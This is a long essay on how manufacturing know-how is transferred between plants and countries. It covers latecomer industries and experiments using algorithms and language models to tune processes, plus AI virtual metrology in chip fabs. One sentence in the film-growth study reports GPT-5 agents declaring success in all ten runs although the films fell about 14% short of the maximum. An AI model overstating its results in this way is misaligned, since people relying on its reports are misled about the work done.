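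This is encouraging for a firm that wants to copy a process, because knowledge built into a fixture or written into a procedure can be sent to another site. It also helps explain how Copy Exactly could work at Intel. Engineers at a receiving site can use a solution without knowing about the problem that led to it, just as workers who get the pad don't need to know about the scratched doors.

However, the second shift inherited the building, the suppliers, the worn and adjusted machines, and managers who could answer questions. No receiving site has that advantage. In the insulator plant, a second shift would inherit the dry press room without having to know about it. The car plant shows that a factory can replace many of its people without losing its performance, but not that a factory elsewhere could reach the same performance with new people and a copy of the equipment.

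Car assembly is also unusually well suited to newcomers. Engineers divide the work into short, repetitive tasks so that a new worker can learn one quickly, and less personal skill is lost when a worker leaves. Hanging a sapphire crystal from a greased thread depends heavily on personal skill, so a laboratory that brought in an evening shift of beginners to do it would probably not get the previous crew's results.

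### Performance and knowledge

All of these studies measure performance and infer knowledge from it. Suppose three insulator plants each close for a year and need 17% more labour when they reopen. At the first the glazer has retired, at the second the dies have rusted, and at the third the powder supplier has gone out of business. A statistician with only output and labour figures would calculate the same λ of 0.96 for all three, although only the first plant has lost any knowledge of its own.

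Even when a plant has lost knowledge, λ does not show whether that knowledge was tacit. A shipyard that lost its drawings in a fire could have the same learning curve as one whose best foreman resigned. The restart of Fogbank production would also look like forgetting, though the original makers had never known about the impurity. To tell these cases apart, researchers need information that production statistics rarely include, such as who left and when, which records survived, and what the plant changed just before its performance recovered.

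## How latecomer industries mastered foreign processes

A country entering an industry for the first time has no earlier experience to rebuild, unlike a plant that reopens after a closure. Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China were all once in that position, and all learned to run processes that foreigners had developed. The findings of two large statistical studies seem to conflict on whether teachers or books made this possible.

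### Knowing enough to learn

Absorptive capacity had helped the Soviet Union copy the B-29. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the term its standard definition: a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. Because this ability builds on existing knowledge, they argued, research helps a firm learn from others as well as invent. Even a laboratory that invents nothing may help its owner understand a rival's invention. A firm that skips one generation of a technology can also fall behind without noticing, because its staff may be unable to judge the next.

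Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar, applied the idea to his own country in a 1997 book. Firms in rich countries usually invent a product first and learn to make it cheaply later. Kim found that Korean firms instead began by buying a mature process as a package and learning to run it. They then copied foreign products, improved on them, and eventually did original research. He thought absorptive capacity had two parts, existing knowledge and the effort staff put into learning, so a firm with little knowledge could partly make up for it by working harder. Managers often got that effort by setting deadlines that looked impossible, which Kim called constructing a crisis.

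### RCA's chips in Taiwan

In 1974, Taiwan's private electronics firms mostly did assembly work and were too small to import chip technology, according to business historian Wang's *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (2003). The government therefore built the first chip factory itself, at the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory.

ITRI licensed a process from the American firm RCA for making chips with features 7 microns wide. RCA was not the most advanced chipmaker, but the Computer History Museum's *1963* explains that RCA had pioneered production of CMOS, a low-power type of chip. Low power suited the digital watches that used ITRI's first chips.

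Chintay Shih, who led the engineers sent to learn manufacturing, described the project in the Computer History Museum's oral history *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). The two sides signed the contract in March 1976. Few of the recruits had made a transistor, but Shih had spent a year and a half at an American computer company's chip plant, and a colleague had worked at another American firm. Shih and this colleague taught the others for about two months before anyone left for the United States.

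The trainees then split into three groups. One learned design at RCA's headquarters. Shih's group learned production and quality control at RCA plants in Ohio and Florida, and the third dealt with buying and testing equipment. RCA provided specifications, but ITRI had to find the suppliers and buy the machines itself. This was slower than buying a finished factory, though it probably taught the staff more about what each machine had to do.

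At university, Shih had made ideas work by removing everything secondary. When he did the same at the American chip plant, the product sometimes stopped working.

The pilot plant opened in October 1977. Popular accounts often put its yield at about 70% within months, compared with about 50% for RCA. A new plant with new machines could plausibly do that well on a simple watch chip, but the comparison means little unless both plants were making the same chip and testing it the same way. Taiwan has also had good reason to repeat the more flattering version.

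Wang puts the whole transfer from RCA to ITRI at three years. Moving the process on to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a new private company, took three more, even though both organizations were in the same country, shared a language, and staff could move between them. Robert Tsao, who met Shih at the railway station in 1976, later ran UMC. The second three years included setting up a company and a factory, so they don't measure relearning alone, but they suggest that a process can remain hard to move even after somebody nearby has mastered it.

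Meanwhile, the leading American and Japanese firms had shrunk their features to 1.5 microns. If every part of a circuit shrinks in proportion, the number that fit on a chip of the same size rises by

(7 / 1.5)² ≈ 22

Taiwan had learned an outdated process, which was valuable largely because it gave the engineers enough experience to understand the next one. TSMC also grew out of ITRI, in 1987.

### Samsung's first memory chips

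Samsung decided in early 1983 to make DRAM, the main working memory of computers. It had already made simple chips for watches and televisions after buying a small Korean chipmaker in the 1970s. Several leading firms refused to sell it a memory design, but Micron, a young American company that needed money, licensed it the design of a 64-kilobit chip.

A chip's design doesn't tell the buyer how to make it in volume. To learn this, Samsung relied heavily on ethnic Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. It opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to employ some of them, and they trained colleagues from Korea. The company reportedly prepared its development team with an overnight march of 64 kilometres, one for each kilobit of the chip's memory. It had a working chip by the end of 1983, after about six months' work, and a factory in 1984.

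Those six months were the time it took to make a working chip, which can come long before a good yield, as Rapidus later found. Samsung's early yields are hard to establish. Its accounts reveal little about them because the price of 64-kilobit chips fell by about 90% in 1984 and 1985, so even a plant with no defective chips would have struggled to make money. Samsung kept investing through years of losses, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker.

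The case fits Kim's account well, since Samsung had some knowledge and made an unusual amount of effort. But the licence, the recruits, the earlier chip business and the money were all present at once, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

Japanese steel companies helped the South Korean steelmaker POSCO plan its first mill and trained several hundred of its staff in their own plants before the mill opened in 1973. The World Bank had doubted that the project made sense, but POSCO was soon profitable, and its staff took over more of the engineering with each expansion. When POSCO planned a second site in the 1980s, the Japanese firms saw it as a competitor and were reluctant to help, but by then it could do much of the work itself and buy equipment elsewhere.

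### The latecomers that failed

ITRI, Samsung and POSCO are famous because they succeeded. Nigeria hired Soviet engineers to build a steelworks at Ajaokuta around 1980 and sent its own engineers abroad to train. The works was nearly complete by the mid-1990s, but its blast furnace produced no iron for decades afterwards. Unfinished railways, unpaid bills and changes of government all contributed.

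A historian who finds that three successful firms all trained their engineers abroad needs to know how many failed firms did the same. If 20 firms did so and only three succeeded, the training may have been necessary, but it didn't make success likely. A better test would follow every plant from the start, including those that did badly, and compare plants that received training with plants that missed it for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The collapse of the alliance between China and the Soviet Union came close to creating such a test.

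### Machines without teachers

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial complexes. The steel part of the programme consisted of 304 plants, each meant to duplicate a particular Soviet plant. Each was supposed to get modern Soviet machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. Deliveries ran late because of fires, floods and railway accidents on the Soviet side, and because the experts' translators needed longer than expected to learn Chinese. In the meantime, the plants started up with old Chinese equipment.

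In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) tracked all 304 plants over four decades using annual reports that the steel industry compiled for the government's internal use.

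Three plants that were meant to be identical show how the differences arose. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before visiting Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a specialist on Chinese steel, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou made high-quality steel under systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and produced an enormous amount of scrap. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

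The statistics show the same pattern. Plants with only the machines produced no more than those with neither for the first two years. Their advantage then grew to 12% by the seventh year, faded, and was no longer statistically significant after 20. Plants that also received training produced 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20, and 48.7% more after 40. The last figure corresponds to the gap growing by about 1% a year:

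1.487^(1/40) ≈ 1.01

The gap grew, which suggests that staff at the trained plants kept learning and did not just benefit from a few tricks the experts passed on in the 1950s. The trained plants were more likely than the others to adopt two later inventions, a process that blows oxygen through molten iron and a machine that casts steel continuously. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to adopt them than plants that had received nothing. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, since staff who never understood their plant's first furnace would find it hard to choose a second.

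The comparison depends on the claim that luck decided what each plant received. Officials could not easily redirect late machines or experts to the most promising sites, because each shipment and team was meant for a particular copied plant. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the groups in output, productivity or workforce in the year before the transfers, and no difference in trend over the previous five years. As in the BioMarin case, that doesn't prove the groups were the same, but a small hidden advantage in 1955 is unlikely to explain a gap of almost half in the 1990s. Managers in a planned economy also had reasons to exaggerate their output. That would bias the result only if trained managers exaggerated more, and their plants later exported more steel to Western buyers, who could check it.

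The exact content of the training is less clear. Engineers attended classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors studied planning and statistical quality control. One new sampling method cut the time needed to find the chemical composition of molten iron from 50 minutes to two. The experts also brought technical data and designs, and took the relevant materials with them when they left. The plants that received only machines therefore lacked documents and lectures as well as demonstrations. The study shows that this whole package mattered a great deal, but not how much of it was tacit knowledge. No plant received training without machines, so it is also unknown how much training would have helped plants with old furnaces.

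### Books in Japanese

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that written knowledge mattered. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Japanese had almost no technical books. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first mechanized cotton mill, could read Dutch, and no English–Japanese dictionary was available, so he had to have an English book on spinning translated into Dutch. The translation took a year.

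Japanese also lacked words for much of what the books described. Government translators coined them from familiar Chinese characters, and official dictionaries spread the new terms. "Telegraph", for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". In the 1880s, the number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 to 2,823. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports until 1883 and around 60% by 1896.

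Many other things changed in Japan in those years, so the researchers asked whether the industries with the most to learn from British technology grew fastest. They measured this by comparing the words in each industry's English-language manuals with the words in British patents. If A lists how often each word appears in the manuals and B does the same for the patents, the similarity is

A · B / (|A| × |B|)

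The score is 1 if a manual and the patents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. For example, if a spinning manual uses "spindle" four times and "boiler" three times, while the patents use them three times and four times, the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A charcoal manual that mentions neither would score zero. The real calculation covers the whole vocabulary and gives less weight to words that appear everywhere. Among real industries, textile yarn scored highest and lead lowest.

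Exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher. After 25 years, an export growing at 17% a year would be about 15 times as large as one that started at the same level and grew at 5%, although many of these industries started from almost nothing. The estimated gain in productivity was smaller, at 1.2 points a year. Countries whose people spoke one of the four well-supplied languages showed a similar but weaker pattern, while on average other countries didn't. In Japan, the pattern was absent before the books appeared, and from 1875 to 1880 exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn.

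The timing is the best evidence that books mattered, but it doesn't rule out the influence of teachers. Before the surge in publishing, the Japanese government had begun hiring foreign instructors and advisers. It hired about 2,400, who worked for an average of four years each. One purchasing agent said Japan should import "a live machine" along with each dead one. The engineering college that opened in the 1870s taught in English under a Scottish head. Its first graduates would have reached senior jobs at about the time translated books became plentiful, and like the books, they would have been most useful in industries that relied on British technology. The similarity score also explains only about a tenth of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries, so a lot of the variation had other causes.

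### When a book is enough

The two findings are compatible because the studies compare different things. China translated Russian textbooks on a large scale in the 1950s, and its stock of technical books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Those books were in principle available to all 304 steel plants, so they can't explain why some plants did better than others. In Japan, the books arrived in a country that had already paid for teachers and was sending most of its boys to school. Juhász and colleagues call written knowledge necessary but not sufficient, and cite China's slow growth under Mao as an example.

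The time and material lost to each mistake probably matter too. A cotton spinner who sets a roller wrongly sees the thread break within seconds. She has wasted very little cotton and can try again, so a translated catalogue that explains the rollers is very useful to her. Several Japanese mills used translations of a British machine maker's catalogues to train their workers.

A blast furnace runs day and night for years. A change in what goes in at the top can take hours to affect the iron at the bottom, and other conditions may have changed by then. A bad enough mistake can let the hearth freeze solid and stop production for weeks. Few managers would let a beginner learn to run one from a book and trial and error. Someone who has seen a furnace go wrong can recognize the early signs and point them out.

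If this explanation is right, translated books should have helped most in industries where mistakes did little damage and were quickly visible. Juhász and colleagues didn't measure that, but their result holds when they exclude textiles, so it isn't only about cotton mills.

The Soviet lectures on chemistry and statistics would be the easy part for a superhuman modeller to replace. The modeller could also translate a manual and, unlike a nineteenth-century book, answer a worker's questions about it. But the manual might still omit a detail like the need for a short lead in the TEA laser, and the workers would still need a furnace to practise on.

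### Who paid for the learning

A latecomer usually makes bad products at high cost for several years, so somebody has to cover its losses. Samsung's other businesses covered the losses on its memory chips. POSCO drew on money that Japan paid South Korea when the two countries restored relations. The Meiji government introduced a land tax, and by 1884 it was collecting about eight times as much revenue per person as China. Northvolt, by contrast, ran out of money before it had learned to make batteries reliably.

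Governments can also protect a new industry by keeping out foreign goods. South Korea did this extensively, but Japan could do little of it. Treaties with the Western powers held Japan's tariffs to about 5% until the end of the 1890s, so its export boom began with almost no tariff protection. One country's experience can't settle whether protection helps, and Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, call the research on the effects of nineteenth-century industrial policies "thin, but growing".

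Many economists think exporting mattered more than protection, because foreign customers can refuse a bad product while customers in a protected home market can't. For this reason, South Korea's government tied cheap loans to export targets. Evidence from the Chinese steel plants suggests that export pressure can help but isn't essential. By 1978, when China began opening to trade, the trained plants already had a lead of about 19% over the machines-only plants, though they had sold almost nothing to the West. The lead then widened, and the trained plants exported about a third more steel to Western countries than the machines-only plants did. Access to better customers may have improved their skills, or they may have exported more because their steel was already good enough to sell.

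An industry can also master a foreign process without the wider policy succeeding. Giorcelli and Li calculate that the Soviet-aided projects returned about two and a half times their cost by 1978. But they also discuss work by Heblich and colleagues, who compared host counties with similar counties that had no projects. The host counties were well ahead in the 1980s but had lost their entire advantage by 2010 because they had specialized too narrowly and innovated less.

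## Controlled experiments with algorithms and language models

In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides what each learner receives, whereas a political quarrel decided which Chinese steel plants got Soviet teachers. The learner can also be an algorithm. Most of these experiments so far use a simulated process because real trials are slow and expensive.

### Lam's etching game

Lam Research is an American company that makes machines for chip factories. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which Lam engineers competed with algorithms at plasma etching. Plasma etching uses an electrically charged gas to cut tiny holes in the surface of a wafer. A player chose 11 settings, such as pressure, power and gas flows. A simulator then returned an image of the hole and six measurements, including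 its depth and its width at the top.

The aim was to get all six measurements into range at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch submitted cost another $1,000, in line with Lam's real costs. Guessing was impractical because only about one random recipe in 33,000 met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played. Three had more than seven years' experience, and they needed about half as much money as the three newcomers to make the same progress. The best of them reached the target after 84 recipes, at a cost of $105,000.

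The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a rough statistical model to the results so far, tries the most promising recipe according to the model, and updates the model. Lam ran three versions 100 times each. They started with 32 random recipes and used neither knowledge of physics nor the images. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. The researchers stopped the others when their cost reached $105,000, except for one, which met the target at $739,000.

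The rules made the game harder for the algorithms. After the first 32 recipes, an algorithm could submit only one at a time, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who submitted four together paid $1,250 each. An algorithm could therefore try only 68 recipes for $105,000. But the run that cost $739,000 used about 385 recipes, which would have cost far more than $105,000 even at the engineers' batch price.

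### Expert first, algorithm last

Lam then let the expert start the job and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the expert's results up to the handover and the range the expert considered sensible for each setting. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, including the expert's share. At the earliest handover point, fewer than half of the runs beat the expert working alone, because the algorithms had too little data. When the handover came later than the best point, Lam paid for more of the expert's recipes without getting much better results from the algorithm.

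The engineers did well at the start because they knew roughly how plasma behaves and could rule out most combinations of settings. Within the expert's ranges, about one random recipe in 370 met the target, 90 times the rate before the ranges were narrowed. The researchers estimated that random guessing within these ranges would beat the expert's cost about 13% of the time. The best algorithm without human help did so 11% of the time. This part of the expert's judgement was easy to write down because it was a list of only 11 ranges, although another etch would need a different list.

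Near the target, the engineers struggled because correcting one measurement tended to spoil another. In a made-up example, a hole is 200 nanometres too shallow and 208 nanometres wide, just under the 210 limit. Each extra notch of power makes the hole 100 nanometres deeper and 4 wider, while each extra notch of gas makes it 20 nanometres shallower and 4 narrower. Two notches of power alone would fix the depth but widen the hole to 216 nanometres. Three notches of each would make it 240 nanometres deeper without changing its width.

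An engineer could work this out for two settings, but it is much harder with 11 settings and six measurements. Lam's engineers changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes, so that they could explain the result. The algorithms changed many settings at once, without an explanation.

The exact saving is uncertain because $52,000 was the median cost of 100 runs, while $105,000 was the cost of a single game by one expert, who might have done better or worse in a second. The general pattern is more reliable because Lam also found a best handover point with other engineers.

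The result is fairly encouraging for copied processes. The receiving site starts with a recipe that works elsewhere, so it should already be near the target, where the algorithms performed best. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have the advantage when a process only needs retuning after a move to another machine, but they didn't test this.

They also chose a simulation partly because real wafers, instruments and machines vary in uncontrolled ways that would have made the results hard to interpret. A receiving site has to deal with this kind of variation. If its etcher had a cooling hose of the wrong length, an algorithm could not discover this by adjusting the 11 settings. It might instead find new settings that hid the problem, a kind of compensation that Intel's Copy Exactly rules forbade.

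### Newer methods, from 2025 and 2026

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested a newer method on the same targets. They trained one neural network to simulate an etching machine and another to generate a recipe for a desired hole. The second network was trained on the simulation, and its output was then adjusted using results from the machine. It met all six targets after five rounds on the machine. The researchers compare this with the 84 recipes Lam's expert used.

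This comparison is unfair to the expert. The "machine" was itself a simulation, and the five rounds don't include the data used to train the first network. The method also needs to know how each measurement would respond to a small change in each setting. Software can calculate this, but on a real etcher, engineers might have to nudge the 11 settings one at a time. Five rounds would then take

5 × (1 + 11) = 60 recipes

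That is still fewer than 84, but the advantage is much smaller, and the training data would reduce it further.

Language models have an advantage that Lam's algorithms lacked, because they have already absorbed a lot of physics and chemistry from text. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5. They had to tune a simulated version of atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so a longer dose eventually adds nothing. If there is plenty of the second gas, the thickness added in each cycle is

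G = G_max × (1 − e^(−kt))

where G_max is the most that one cycle can add, t is the length of the first gas's dose and k measures how fast that gas reacts. If k is 1 per second, a dose of three seconds gives 95% of the maximum.

The agents had to find doses that were just long enough. They usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human researchers report for similar work, and the median result was 2% below the maximum. However, repeated runs of the same task gave quite different answers. On one slow process, GPT-5 started with very short doses and reported success in all ten runs, although the film grew on average 14% less per cycle than it could have. On another process, o3 needed an average of 21 experiments without help, but only 13 when given one sentence of know-how, that the first gas probably had a low vapour pressure.

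Yanguas-Gil then added a fault that made the film keep growing for as long as the dose lasted. The o3 agent recognized the fault in only 14 of 30 runs. Its reasoning was largely sound, but when it missed the fault, it had generally not tried doses long enough to reveal it. A better modeller would probably have asked for a longer dose, but someone would still have had to run that experiment.

In both the Lam game and the film-growth test, someone had already decided which settings mattered. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language model that can also write new rules. Its task is to correct the pattern on a chip mask so that light prints the intended shape on the wafer. When one spot prints badly, engineers often add a special rule for it, which a search over fixed settings cannot find. The model gets process manuals, tools for examining the layout and ten trials per case on commercial software.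 This setup is closer to what process engineers do, but the feedback comes from software instead of printed wafers.

### What experts do and what they say

A firm could have a language model study what experts do instead of asking them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 short written conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o had to work out the steps that experts follow. For comparison, they used a three-step account of the same skill that an earlier team had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

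In a preregistered experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. Four of the five groups, which had 85 to 99 people each, received written guidance. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers calculated how far the novices' scores fell below those of experts who had answered the same pupils.

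| Guidance for the novices | Average shortfall, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three-step account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The best guidance reduced the shortfall by 0.52 points more than the experts' account did, a statistically significant difference. The conversations clearly helped, but so did the format, since GPT-4o lost its advantage when it was restricted to three steps. Novices using the experts' account had to choose among ten strategies and ten intentions. GPT-4o's unrestricted version had eight steps, including simple instructions such as acknowledging the pupil's effort. The experts' account may therefore have done worse partly because it was harder to use.

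Almost all of the advantage over the experts' account was in the scores for caring, where the gap was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies from the most successful group opened with a remark such as "Good try". Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in broadly the same order as GPT-4o (correlation 0.71), but agreed with it less on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether the pupils learned more.

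The strength of the model also mattered. In a related test, language models wrote the replies themselves, and guidance that a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, drew from the conversations led to worse replies than the experts' account did. Models released in late 2025 did well, so a superhuman model might extract more.

Written tutoring is an imperfect guide to physical work because a tutoring transcript contains nearly everything the tutor does, whereas a transcript of the glazer's shift at the insulator plant would leave out how she moves the paddle. Cameras and sensors could record more, but someone would have to decide what to measure. Written instructions are also easier to apply in tutoring. A novice tutor can praise a pupil's effort as soon as she reads the instruction to do so, but a novice glazer who reads "like cream" still has to learn what that feels like.

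Even so, like the Fogbank case, the experiment supports recording what workers do as well as what they say.

### Interviewing an imaginary company

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent for cases where no single person knows the whole answer. It interviews employees and pieces together what they know. They tested it only in simulation, where it had to find out what the columns in a data table meant by questioning language models that played the staff of invented companies.

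At the start of each simulation, one employee knew everything about the table. Facts then spread among colleagues like an infection, at a rate that fell over time:

β(t) = β₀ × e^(−γt)

Here β₀ is the initial rate of spread and γ determines how quickly people stop passing a fact on. The agent knew the company's formal hierarchy but not its informal friendships. It started with junior staff, followed their suggestions about whom to ask next, and kept revising its description of the table. It recovered the complete description in 94.9% of 864 simulations, and could do this without reaching the original expert.

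Each fact was available in words from the start and known to at least one employee, so the result is relevant to undocumented knowledge that people could explain if asked. A kiln foreman who fears for his job may share less than a language model playing an employee.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help with physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

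Only nine people succeeded, too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 19% to succeed with the internet and 40% with language models. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

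A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. Together, these results are weak evidence of a modest benefit.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. That fits Collins's idea of ostensive knowledge, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe. About 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image, so the models' answers were based only on what these novices described, and a novice who doesn't know which detail matters may leave it out.

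The trial also gives a reason not to assume that a practical skill needs a teacher. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor.

### From these experiments to a factory

The experiments differ in whether the process was physical, whether the algorithm or language model had an expert's data, and whether it controlled the process or advised people. Each experiment leaves a different question about factories untested.

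| Study | Process | Expert input | Role of the algorithm or model | Untested question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues | Simulated etching | None at first, then results and ranges | Chose settings | Can it find a cause outside the listed settings? |
| Gu and colleagues | Simulated etching | No expert's results | Chose settings | How many real wafers would it need? |
| Yanguas-Gil | Simulated film growth | None, or a brief hint | Chose doses | Can it spot a fault while a real machine drifts? |
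| *VPEvolve* | Mask-correction software | Process manuals | Wrote rules and settings | Do its rules work on printed wafers? |
| Cho and colleagues | Written tutoring | Experts' replies | Advised novices | Can sensors capture a physical skill well enough? |
| Zuin and colleagues | Simulated company | Facts held by simulated staff | Interviewed staff | Will real workers share what they know? |
| Hong and colleagues | Physical laboratory | Public sources only | Advised novices | Would a visiting expert help more than a model? |

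In a more direct test, researchers would start with two matched production lines and secretly change one detail on the second, such as the length of a hose. Teams trying to restore the second line's yield would get an AI with the first line's records, a visitor who had worked on that line, or neither. The researchers could then compare how long each team took.

Such a test would be expensive. At Lam's prices, 300 attempts on real wafers, each limited to $105,000, could cost up to $31.5 million. A test with 20 attempts in each of the three groups would cost at most $6.3 million under the same limit, plus the cost of the production lines. It could detect only a large difference between the groups, but a firm would need to see a large difference before it stopped sending experienced staff to a new plant.

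## What AI systems in working factories capture

Many factories already use AI on production lines, mostly to predict a measurement, adjust a setting or answer a worker's question. These jobs are narrower than replacing a visiting expert. Much of the evidence comes from chip plants because their machines record so much data.

### Predicting a measurement

Engineers usually measure the thickness of a deposited film on only a sample of wafers, because measuring takes time and costly instruments. They estimate the thickness on the rest using virtual metrology. Software logs the temperature, pressure and gas flow while the machine processes each wafer, and often reduces each log to a few numbers, such as its average and peak. Engineers fit a model that links these numbers to thickness on the measured wafers, then apply it to the unmeasured ones.

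Han, Lee and Ko (2026), in *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, tested a model of this kind on 804 production wafers from Intel. They scored its predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. A model that does worse than that has a negative score. Theirs scored 0.72 on 126 wafers it had not seen, so its typical error was still about half the wafers' natural spread:

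√(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.53

A much simpler neural network scored 0.71. The study is a preprint, one of its authors works at Intel, and the scores cover only one of the two types of film on the wafers.

Experts chose 30 machine variables from more than 1,000 before the model was trained. Their choice was itself a form of know-how, and the model couldn't learn from the variables they left out.

### Correcting the next batch

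Run-to-run control uses the latest result to choose the next setting. Suppose engineers control a film's thickness through the deposition time. A simple model of the machine is

y = b × u + d

where y is the thickness, u is the time, b is the thickness added per second and d is an offset that drifts as the machine ages. After each measurement, the controller updates its estimate of the offset:

new d = w × (y − b × u) + (1 − w) × old d

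The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The controller then calculates the next time:

next u = (target − new d) / b

For example, if the target is 100 nanometres, the machine adds 2 nanometres a second and the estimated offset is zero, the controller chooses 50 seconds. Suppose the film is only 96 nanometres thick, which implies an offset of −4. With a weight of 0.5, the controller moves its estimate halfway, to −2, and chooses 51 seconds. If the machine doesn't drift any further, the next two films are 98 and 99 nanometres thick. A higher weight would correct the error sooner but would also make the controller react more to measurement errors.

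*Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) points out that measurements often arrive late, so the controller corrects for the machine's state several wafers earlier. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021) explains that virtual metrology can help by estimating the measurements for every wafer.

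The South Korean memory maker SK hynix has used virtual metrology in thin-film deposition since December 2022, and first claimed that it cut process variability by 21.5% on average. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI based Virtual Metrology solution Panoptes VM 2.0* later reported a cut of about 29% when the software's estimates fed the process controls. Both figures are unaudited company claims, and SK hynix has invested in Gauss Labs, which makes the software. If "variability" means variance, a 29% cut would reduce the standard deviation by only about 16%.

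In *Advanced process control by machine learning-based virtual metrology*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) also reported more even films in a plant that makes many different products, but they showed the improvement in simulations of the controls.

Run-to-run control can keep a film at the right thickness without anyone learning why the machine drifted. For this reason, Intel's engineers banned compensating adjustments when transferring a process.

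### Finding the odd chamber

Chip machines process wafers in sealed chambers, and chambers built to the same design can behave differently. One cause is the film that builds up inside a chamber between cleanings. According to slides by Jayaram (2024) of Siemens, which sells manufacturing software, this buildup changes how fast film grows on the wafers. A chamber due for cleaning will therefore behave differently from an identical one that has just been cleaned.

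In chamber matching, also called tool matching, engineers look for such differences and try to remove them. For measuring and testing equipment, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology* describes engineers checking each machine against a standard wafer and then adjusting its hardware until the important outputs agree. Production chambers are harder to match because plants often have no ideal chamber to use as a reference.

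In *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues at Samsung (2025) propose comparing the machines with each other instead. For each sensor, they group similar readings from all the machines, treat the largest group as normal, and score the sensor by how far the readings stray from that group. In one example, seven machines formed the main group and three formed another. A machine's score is the average of its sensors' scores.

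Engineers can use the sensor scores to decide where to look, but they still have to find out why the readings differ. The largest group of chambers may also be the wrong standard, since most of the chambers could be overdue for cleaning. The Samsung team found a correlation above 0.95 between its best scores and the spread of the sensor data. This confirms that the scores pick up unusual spread, but it doesn't show that machines with high scores make worse wafers.

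Virtual metrology helps here too, because engineers can compare machines on every wafer instead of a small sample. SK hynix (2026) says data from its production lines show that the method reveals differences that were previously hard to analyse. Since 2025, the company has also used software that ranks inputs by how much they influence predictions of how well successive chip layers line up. The announcement gives no figure for how much either tool improved yield.

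### Simulating the line

A digital twin is a simulation of a machine or production line, updated with data from the real one. Engineers can try a change on the twin before they risk it in the factory. If the insulator plant's presses make 120 blanks an hour and its kiln takes 100, a twin would show that 160 blanks would be waiting for the kiln after an eight-hour shift and that buying another press would only lengthen the queue.

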